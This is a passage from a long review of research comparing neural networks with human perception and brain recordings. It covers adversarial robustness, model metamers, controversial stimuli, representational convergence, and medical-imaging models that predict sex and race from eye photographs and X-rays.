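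| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network is therefore more robust than the standard benchmark suggests, and 100% accuracy is the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the results of networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. The curves predict that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%. This is close to the human estimate, so invalid images may account for much of the apparent limit. But people could recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images, so most of the network's errors were real.

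The exact figures are uncertain. All three people belonged to the research team, and the human estimate assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which nobody checked. If an attack had replaced the horse in one of these images and the network still answered "horse", the benchmark would have counted that answer as correct. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so the human scores do not measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

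### Different pictures with the same representation

Researchers can also search for two pictures that a network treats as the same but that look completely different to people, the reverse of an adversarial example. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call these model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The name comes from the study of colour, where two physically different lights can look identical.

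The researchers made each metamer by choosing a photograph and a stage of the network, then adjusting random static until its representation at that stage nearly matched the photograph's. Each stage of these networks uses only the output of earlier ones, so two pictures that match at a suitable stage also match at every later stage and get the same label. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should be able to recognise the metamer as belonging to the photograph's class.

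Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. Those from late stages often looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance among 16 categories. Feather and colleagues found this with all ten standard image networks they tested, including five trained on larger datasets. They found a similar decline with two networks trained to recognise spoken words. People tried to identify the word in the middle of two-second clips, but the late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

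Neither training on labels nor reliance on texture seems to be the main cause. Networks trained without labels produced equally poor metamers at their final stages, and so did networks trained on repainted photographs to reduce their reliance on texture. Adversarial training helped considerably, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-stage metamers much less well than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers ($\rho = 0.31$, $p = 0.099$). A network can thus become insensitive to small changes that people ignore while remaining insensitive to large differences that people notice.

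Much of what a network ignores seems peculiar to that network. When people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks tended to misclassify them too. Nakkiran's attacks that did not transfer to other networks exploited similar peculiarities, although they started from recognisable photographs.

The test starts from static, and training never requires a classifier to tell static from a cat. Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search, which made an ordinary network's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. Starting from static still limits what we can conclude. Metamers are good evidence that a network's "cat" region contains many images that no person would call a cat, but they are weaker evidence about where the network divides cats from dogs.

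### Pictures on which two networks disagree

Controversial stimuli test that division more directly. A program searches for a picture that two networks confidently put in different classes. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and good models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so they can't show which model is most like a person. Showing people an ambiguous shape that one model labels 3 and another labels 7 is more informative.

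The 2019 preprint of *Controversial stimuli* points out that people can't agree with both models, so any answer counts against at least one of them. The researchers also don't need to know the correct label, so they don't have to decide whether an altered picture still belongs to its original class.

The method has since spread beyond object recognition. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) applies it to six models of face perception. With faces chosen to be controversial, every layer of each model made clearly different predictions from every layer of the others. Natural inputs may not distinguish between models even when their training differs a lot. For example, *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that ordinary and adversarially trained networks make nearly identical predictions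 of brain responses to natural sounds.

The original work, published as *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020), compared networks on digits and CIFAR-10 images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. When an ordinary network disagreed with an adversarially trained one, people tended to side with the adversarially trained one. When two adversarially trained networks disagreed, the pictures were often unrecognisable, so people's answers revealed little about how they divide one class from another.

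Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that a trained image generator could produce. For networks $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$ and target classes $A$ and $B$, their program looked for a picture $x$ that minimised

$$-\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x),$$

which is low only if the first network gives a high probability to $A$ and the second gives a high probability to $B$. They used four adversarially trained networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They kept three pictures for each pair of networks and each ordered pair of classes, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture, choosing between the two target classes with no time limit.

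On pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched people's individual answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched those answers between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The design forces the networks' scores to average 50%, because two networks always give opposite answers to a picture and each human answer matches exactly one of them. A network that divided the classes as people do would have scored far above 50% and pulled the others below it, but none of the four stood out in this way.

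A fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they matched a participant's answer 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. These networks clearly share something with human judgement, but their agreement with people is well below the agreement between people. The pictures were chosen because robust networks disagreed about them, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably much smaller.

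This is compatible with the strong effects that Gaziv and colleagues found. They used one robust network to determine the direction of each change, and people's judgements often changed accordingly. Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which robust networks disagree, so people could not agree with all of the networks. A network's boundary can be close to the human one in many directions and far from it in others.

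## Comparing internal representations with human judgements and brains

Two systems with different decision boundaries could still represent the same things as similar. To check this, researchers compare a network's representations with people's similarity judgements or with brain recordings, and the result depends heavily on the method of comparison.

### Three measures and what they can miss

The simplest measure needs no brain recordings. A person looks at three pictures and picks the odd one out. THINGS, a public collection of object photographs, comes with 4.7 million of these choices about 1,854 pictures. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, get the same kind of choice from a model. They compute the similarity $S_{ab}$ of two pictures by multiplying the matching numbers in their representations and adding up the products. The odd one out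 is then the picture that isn't in the most similar pair. Because people's choices vary, the model gives each picture a probability:

$$p(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

A higher $T$ makes the choices more random. Suppose a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, each has a similarity of 0 to a car, and $T$ is 1. The model then picks the car with probability $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or 79%.

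Two people agree on the odd one out in only about two-thirds of randomly chosen picture triplets, so no model can predict every choice. A choice also doesn't show why it was made. A model might pick a car as the odd one out because the other two pictures show animals, or because those two contain a similar brown speckle.

Researchers can also use representational similarity analysis. They compute the similarity of every pair of items in the model, do the same for brain activity or people's ratings, and correlate the two sets of similarities. With 108 items there are $108 \times 107/2 = 5{,}778$ pairs. This method avoids having to match individual units with individual neurons, but large contrasts can dominate the result. If half the pictures show animals and half show vehicles, any system that separates the two groups will score well, however it arranges the animals.

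Comparisons with single neurons usually rely on regression. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used recordings from monkeys that had looked at 2,560 images. These included 168 electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. The procedure has four steps:

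- Choose the layer of the network that corresponds best to the brain region.
- For each electrode, use 90% of the images to find the weighted sum of the layer's units that best matches the recorded response.
- Predict the responses to the other 10% and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
- Repeat this ten times, average the results, and divide by the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows.

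The regression can give a weight of zero to any unit that doesn't help. A model could therefore contain thousands of units with no counterpart in the brain and still get a perfect score. The result is also only a correlation. Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, warns that methods of this kind need support from experiments that test causes directly.

### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks with different designs, data and training objectives are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are the shadows here. (Researchers in AI alignment discuss a related idea under the name "natural abstractions".)

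To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues listed each item's nearest neighbours in two representations and calculated the average share of neighbours that appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than weak models were. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures.

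"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks come to represent data in similar ways. First, each added task rules out some of the representations that worked for the earlier tasks. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, which limits how many ways a large network will fit the same data. The first reason partly answers the underdetermination argument, since fewer representations fit the labels for thousands of tasks than the labels for one.

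For one kind of training there is a mathematical argument. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ occurred close together in time. Its ideal representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events shared either, the probabilities would be the same for pictures as for sentences. A network trained on pictures and another trained on sentences would then learn the same similarities.

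Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them, but Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions brought the two kinds of model closer. They also acknowledge that researchers often set out to build human-like systems, which could produce some convergence by itself. Networks trained on the same photographs might also converge on predictive patterns that people can't perceive, so agreement between models isn't enough to show that they agree with people.

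Agreement between language and vision models was also modest. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, so fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects weak alignment or strong alignment plus noise.

### How much of the convergence is an artefact

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some common measures of similarity between representations rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more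 likely to occur by chance.

Their correction is to shuffle the items, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations would rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

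A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 becomes only 0.08.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, scores on a standard measure of the whole arrangement correlated at 0.86 with how good the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour measure hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. The expected score on this measure for two unrelated representations is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items that is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is low but well above chance.

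The models' representations still matched in which things are near each other, but not in how near they are or how the whole set is arranged. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

Philosophical critics question whether convergence between models, even if it is real, would mean that the models are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation, and that the hypothesis needs a better account of what makes a representation be about something. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. For comparing models with people, finding out what the models share is the more pressing problem.

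### What 162 vision models share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) passed 22,248 THINGS pictures through 162 vision models and made a similarity table for each model. They broke each table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a number that is zero or higher. For example, one dimension might have high values for food and another for red things. Finally, they matched each model's dimensions with those of every other model and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

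The most universal dimension scored 0.54. When the researchers reran the analysis on the same model, the dimensions typically matched at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions differed noticeably between models. People who looked at the top pictures for each dimension found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. The universal dimensions mostly grouped pictures by what they showed, such as animals or household objects.

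Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting IT recordings from monkeys ($r = 0.74$) and people's odd-one-out choices ($r = 0.76$). Mahner and colleagues then split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more model-specific half. The universal half predicted the monkey recordings better, and it predicted 42% of human choices, compared with 37% for the model-specific half and 33% for guessing. On human choices it was therefore more than twice as far above chance, but still far below the two-thirds on which people agree. Universality rose in eight of the nine models that were trained further on human similarity judgements.

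These results support the idea that what models share is also closer to what people and monkeys share. But universality had almost no correlation with accuracy on ImageNet ($-0.04$) or with the number of weights (0.08), so the results don't support the idea that larger or more accurate models share more. Huh and colleagues had found that competent models resembled each other more, but the two groups used different measures of similarity and different tests of competence, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. The low correlations still weaken the case that scale alone will make models human-like.

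Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". When they removed dimensions one at a time, model-specific dimensions mattered as much to a model's similarity table as universal ones.

### Whether better models fit brains better

For some years, more accurate models also predicted neurons better, as they should if training for accuracy drives models towards brain-like representations. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this trend ended at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best models explained about half the variance in responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. As accuracy rose further, models fitted IT responses less well.

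They found a similar reversal in a second set of IT recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. Of the hundreds of models they tested, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also compared which parts of a picture matter to people and to models. In an online game, people highlighted the regions they thought would help someone recognise the object. For the models, the researchers computed how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the model's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, capturing about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate models matched much less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

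Gokce and Schrimpf found a different pattern. They trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions, varying the design, the number of weights and the number of training images. Neural fit rose at first and then levelled off, but behavioural fit kept rising. Their curves for the two scores are

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06},$$

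where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. The neural score can never exceed 0.48 on this curve, while the behavioural score approaches a perfect 1. It does so extremely slowly, though. Halving the remaining gap takes $2^{1/0.06}$, or about 100,000, times as much computation. More training images helped more than more weights.

The two groups therefore disagree on whether neural fit falls or levels off, and they report opposite trends for human behaviour. The conflict over behaviour arises partly because they measured different things. Gokce and Schrimpf tested whether models confuse the same objects as primates do, using 240 images and a simple classifier fitted to each model's representation. Linsley and colleagues tested which pixels matter. A model could confuse a dog with a bear as often as people do and still base its answer on the background.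 The earlier comparisons of errors on distorted images fit this explanation, since models trained on more data also made more human-like errors.

The models also differed. Linsley and colleagues used existing models, many of them trained on internet-scale data, while Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own, mainly on ImageNet and ecoset. Gokce and Schrimpf's prediction of near-perfect behavioural fit extrapolates far beyond the models they trained.

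The newest evidence favours a plateau in neural fit. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, repeated the analysis on eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys to brain scans of people. Neural fit saturated in all eight. Their curve can only rise or level off, so it couldn't have shown a decline by itself, but larger models that they left out when fitting the curve also followed it. Neither group found that scale keeps improving neural fit.

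Some of the gap between models' predictions and brain recordings may come from the experiments rather than the models. Gokce and colleagues got their largest gains by using more brain recordings to fit the regression, and these gains kept growing with the logarithm of the number of recordings. A linear fit from one monkey's neurons to another's is also imperfect, so we shouldn't expect a model to explain 100% of the variance.

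### Predicting the model from the brain

Using regression to test how well a model's units predict neurons, called forward predictivity, doesn't reveal anything in the model that the brain lacks. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore also measured how well neurons predict the model's units, called reverse predictivity.

Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), it used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, on varied backgrounds, and 300 more in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. Models that explained about half the variance in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex often contained many units that IT activity could not predict. Each monkey's IT activity predicted the other's about equally well.

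Muzellec and Kar distinguish "common" units, which IT can predict, from "unique" units, which it can't. The common units also predicted behaviour better. Mahner and colleagues found something similar for universal dimensions, which they defined by comparing models with each other rather than with brains.

The asymmetry might arise partly because a layer usually has far more units than a monkey has electrodes, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) kept the network's design, and therefore its number of units, fixed and added a training term that concentrated the variation in fewer directions. The share of variance in the model's units that IT explained rose from 12% to as much as 29%.

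This came at a cost to forward predictivity. To summarise both directions, Kostousov and colleagues used the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2 R_{\text{fwd}} R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}} + R_{\text{rev}}},$$

which is high only if both values are high. It rose from about 20% to 31%. Working backwards from these figures, forward predictivity ended at roughly a third of the variance, so the loss was probably larger than the "modest" reduction they describe. They tested only one network design and one set of recordings.

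*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a stricter version of the two-way test. Researchers first identify the kinds of mapping that relate one animal's brain to another's, then allow only those mappings between model and brain. Under these mappings, a good model should match an animal's brain as well as another member of the species does.

### A shared core beside private dimensions

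The finding that models and brains share universal dimensions seems to conflict with the finding that brains fail to predict much of what is in the models. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, suggests that both findings are correct and that the measures weight dimensions differently. Similarity tables mostly reflect the directions in which a representation varies a lot. A model could have many other directions in which it varies only a little, and these would hardly affect the table.

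Suppose a brain has ten independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 10. A model has the same ten, plus 990 that the brain lacks, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each of the model's units carries one dimension. If we compute similarities by multiplying activations unit by unit and adding the products, the extra dimensions contribute only about 1% of the variance in the model's similarity table, although they make up 99% of its dimensions.

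| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of the two similarity tables | 0.995 |
| Variance in the brain that the model explains | 100% |
| Average variance in the model's units that the brain explains | 1% |

The first two rows suggest a near-perfect model of the brain, although 99% of the model's units have nothing to do with it.

Mineault thinks the private dimensions may include brittle features like those Ilyas and colleagues described. As evidence, he points out that adversarially trained networks had higher reverse predictivity in Muzellec and Kar's study. His explanation would connect the internal mismatch with the tests on synthesised pictures, where adversarially trained networks were also closer to people.

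The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Mahner and colleagues extracted 50 dimensions from each model's similarity table, so these should mostly reflect the model's stronger directions. Yet many were specific to one model and contributed as much to the table as the universal ones. Models therefore seem to differ in some of their main dimensions as well as in many weak ones.

### When the best fit comes from the wrong model

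In both odd-one-out tests and regressions, researchers often adjust a model's representation to fit the data. This is reasonable, because a model might contain the right information in the wrong proportions. But the adjustment can be very flexible. Avitan and Golan multiplied each representation by a full table of weights, which has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers for a layer of 2,048 units. After fitting, several of their 20 models predicted human choices almost as well as the variation between people allows, and no single model was significantly better than all the others.

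To test whether the model that predicts best in such a comparison is the right one, they used one fitted model to generate artificial odd-one-out choices, with as much randomness as people show. Then they fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch and checked which predicted new choices best. If the method works, it should be the model that generated the data.

With a few thousand triplets, the model that had generated the data won less than 20% of the time, where chance is 5%. With 100,000 triplets, which Avitan and Golan give as typical of a small experiment, it still won less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it won less than 80% of the time. The mistakes were systematic, and one CLIP model repeatedly won on data that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

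Less flexible fitting made it easier to identify the right model but made the predictions less accurate, so no setting is best for both. The problem is worse in real experiments, because the candidate models don't include the human mind itself.

A high score after flexible fitting therefore shows that a model contains information that can be used to predict human choices. It is weak evidence that the model organises that information as people do, and small differences between the top models may mean nothing. The 42% and 37% that Mahner and colleagues report are less affected by this problem, because they didn't adjust the dimensions to fit the human choices. The size of the problem is unknown for regressions on neurons, because Avitan and Golan simulated only behaviour. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing items on which the models disagree, as experiments with controversial stimuli do.

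### Sentences with the same words

The choice of items matters just as much for language. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, scanned the brains of 30 people while they read 108 sentences. The sentences formed six groups, each built from similar words. One group started from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and some of its variants swapped who did what to whom. The researchers compared similarity tables from the brain's language areas with tables from several kinds of model.

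Across all pairs of sentences, every model's table correlated positively with the brain's. This is a weak test, because the sentences in most pairs use different words, so any model can tell them apart. The 918 pairs within the groups are harder, because a model has to represent the roles the words play. The table gives the correlations for those pairs. Other volunteers supplied the ratings.

| Source of the similarities | With brain activity | With people's ratings |
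|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer language models | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word meanings for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, when asked to rate the pairs | not tested | 0.838 |

The transformers' representations of sentences with swapped roles were too similar. Models that represent roles explicitly did better, although the best correlation with the brain was still tiny. The model with separate meanings for each role also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles, so a language model supplied the information that the transformers' representations seemed to underuse.

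The reviewers of *When word order matters* raised further doubts. One pointed out that a transformer did best when the analysis included all sentences, and that a different way of computing similarity could turn a negative correlation positive. The correlations for the role-based models were also strongest in the visual cortex, and correcting for visual activity weakened them elsewhere. Some of the apparent match could therefore come from how the sentences looked on the screen.

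Even people's own ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity on the harder sentence pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have differed too much, since the raters compared two sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read one at a time. Whatever the reason, a model that matches people's judgements may not match their brain scans.

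## Medical images and Go: models that use what people do not see

When a model's decision differs from people's judgement, asking more people doesn't show whether the model has found a real pattern or made a mistake. An independent fact can show this, such as the patient's sex in a medical record when a model predicts it from a photograph of the eye, or the winner of a game of Go when a model chooses the moves. These facts don't depend on what a doctor can see in the photograph or what spectators thought of the moves.

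### Sex in photographs of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict facts about patients from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The photographs came from 284,335 patients. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient for whom the answer is yes than to one for whom it is no. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1.

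The model predicted sex from retinal images with an AUC of 0.97 in both test groups, one of 12,026 patients and one of 999. Eye doctors tested on this task perform at chance, according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. The model was less accurate on other facts, such as smoking, for which its AUC was 0.71.

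Both test groups came from the same two collections as the training photographs, so these results don't show how well the networks would do elsewhere. Other studies show that models can predict sex from photographs taken at new centres, though eye disease can make them less accurate. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that correctly classified 86.5% of new photographs from its own collection and 78.6% of 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre. Much of the drop came from patients with disease in the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. In healthy eyes at the new centre, accuracy was 85.4%. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of clinic patients.

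Researchers can explain part of the networks' success. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier experiment in which a simple statistical formula predicted the sex of young adults from features that people can name and measure, with an AUC of 0.78. Women's retinas reflected more green and blue light, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) was more oval, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) adds that women's retinas are thinner around the fovea, even after adjusting for the length of the eye. A network may be combining many small differences like these, none of which would be enough to determine sex alone. But the formula's AUC is well below the networks' 0.97, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*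 (2026) still calls the features the networks use elusive.

Delavari and colleagues tried to use the signal to learn something medical. They used 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Their two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Heat maps of the regions that affected the predictions highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. Diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently, but Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that the maps can't confirm this, because they don't show which features within those regions affected the predictions.

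### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this on nine datasets, which included chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks. They compared the networks' predictions with the race patients had reported for themselves, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one. The networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals.

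The team then tested simpler explanations, such as differences in body build or disease, and degraded the images to see what the networks needed.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
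| Chest X-rays of at least 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |

The networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. When Gichoya and colleagues kept only the high spatial frequencies, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. The team found no region, range of spatial frequencies or bodily difference between patients that explained the networks' performance.

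### Models that learned the hospital

A network can also predict a medical fact from information unrelated to the patient's body. In 2018, Zech and colleagues published a set of pneumonia models that used chest X-rays from three hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the models did substantially worse at other hospitals than at the one that had supplied their training images. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* explains that the models had predicted pneumonia by learning where the X-ray was taken.

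Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 300 patients at A have pneumonia but only 20 at B. A model that recognises the hospital and ignores the lungs has an AUC of

$$\frac{1 + P(A \mid \text{pneumonia}) - P(A \mid \text{no pneumonia})}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.94 - 0.42}{2} = 0.76.$$

That looks like a fairly good diagnostic test. Within either hospital, the same model scores 0.5.

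Recognising the source of an image may also have inflated some of the results on race. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) removed all structure from 298,827 chest X-rays and kept only the share of pixels with each shade of grey. From these shares alone, a program distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77 on the pooled images, but the best programs of this kind scored only between 0.58 and 0.73 in the separate collections. About two-thirds of the images came from MIMIC, a public collection in which 18% of the images showed Black patients, compared with 40% in the rest. By the formula above, knowing only whether an image came from MIMIC would give an AUC of 0.63. Recognising the source can't explain the whole result, because some signal remains within single collections.

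Other follow-ups point away from anatomy. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including those from new institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, carried over poorly to new institutions, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that happened to differ between the groups. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that the signal for race lay mostly outside the heart, in fat under the skin and in image artefacts. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *RadDiff* that networks tell racial groups apart by how staff took the images. This evidence is weaker because it comes from an automated system for describing differences between sets of X-rays, and the system's first answer was right only 47% of the time on its own benchmark.

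But Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still predict race when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of machine. The question is still open. Since race is a social category, the answer may well be a mixture of bodily differences, living conditions and hospital practice.

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal that it relies on an accident of data collection, as it did with the pneumonia models, but not if the hospitals share that accident. If staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model that recognises the portable machine will do well everywhere.

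### Changing the image

Another approach is to remove something from the image and see whether the model's answer changes. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) tested both radiologists and networks this way in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. They blurred mammograms from 720 breast examinations by varying amounts. Ten radiologists judged each examination once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, and five networks judged every examination at every level.

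The results depended on the type of lesion. Some cancers appear as microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium. Blur made these harder for both radiologists and networks to detect. Slight blur affected only the radiologists, but as blur increased, the networks kept getting worse after the radiologists' performance had stopped falling. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur had almost no effect on radiologists but made the networks much worse. When Makino and colleagues analysed both types of lesion together, radiologists and networks looked about equally sensitive to blur.

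The published version of *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* adds that radiologists can see most of these levels of blur. Radiologists evidently didn't need the fine detail to judge soft tissue lesions, and neither did the networks once the researchers had retrained them on blurred images. Makino and colleagues therefore call the detail spurious, but their experiment shows only that it was unnecessary. They guess that the networks relied on the borders of lesions. A border is a real sign of a lesion, but risky to rely on because dense breast tissue often hides it. The sample also included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

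For microcalcifications, the networks used some fine detail outside the areas that radiologists had marked as suspicious, and Makino and colleagues leave open whether this was an accident or a new sign of disease. A study of radiologists makes the second possibility more credible. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) briefly showed 34 radiologists mammograms that had been judged normal, some from women who developed cancer two to three years later. When the researchers removed the coarsest detail, the radiologists got better at picking out these women. So fine detail can contain early signs of cancer, and coarse detail may distract people from them. The benefit appeared at two of the four filter settings but not at the setting between them, so the finding needs repeating.

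Researchers have also tried to remove the signal for race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks to diagnose disease, then tested how well an added layer could predict race from their representations. On X-rays from a new source, the AUC for race was 0.62, far below what networks trained to recognise race achieve, so a network need not retain much of the racial information it could learn. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered it to 0.57, but diagnosis fell to 0.696. On X-rays from the original source, neither method made much difference.

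Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) attempt a more exact intervention in *AI alignment in medical imaging*. They train an image generator to produce versions of an X-ray that differ only in the patient's race, then check whether a diagnostic model changes its answer. On artificial data, the test detected 96.1% of biased models but also wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones. The method assumes that the generator can separate race from everything else in the image, which is hard to verify while nobody knows what in an X-ray reveals a patient's race.

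### Artefacts that can still be useful

The best evidence that a signal is real is an explanation of its cause. The shape of the optic disc is a modest example, because it differs between men and women and people can measure it without a network. Knowing the cause also lets us predict when the signal will fail. If we know that a model relies on the borders of lesions, we should anticipate trouble with dense breasts before any patient is harmed.

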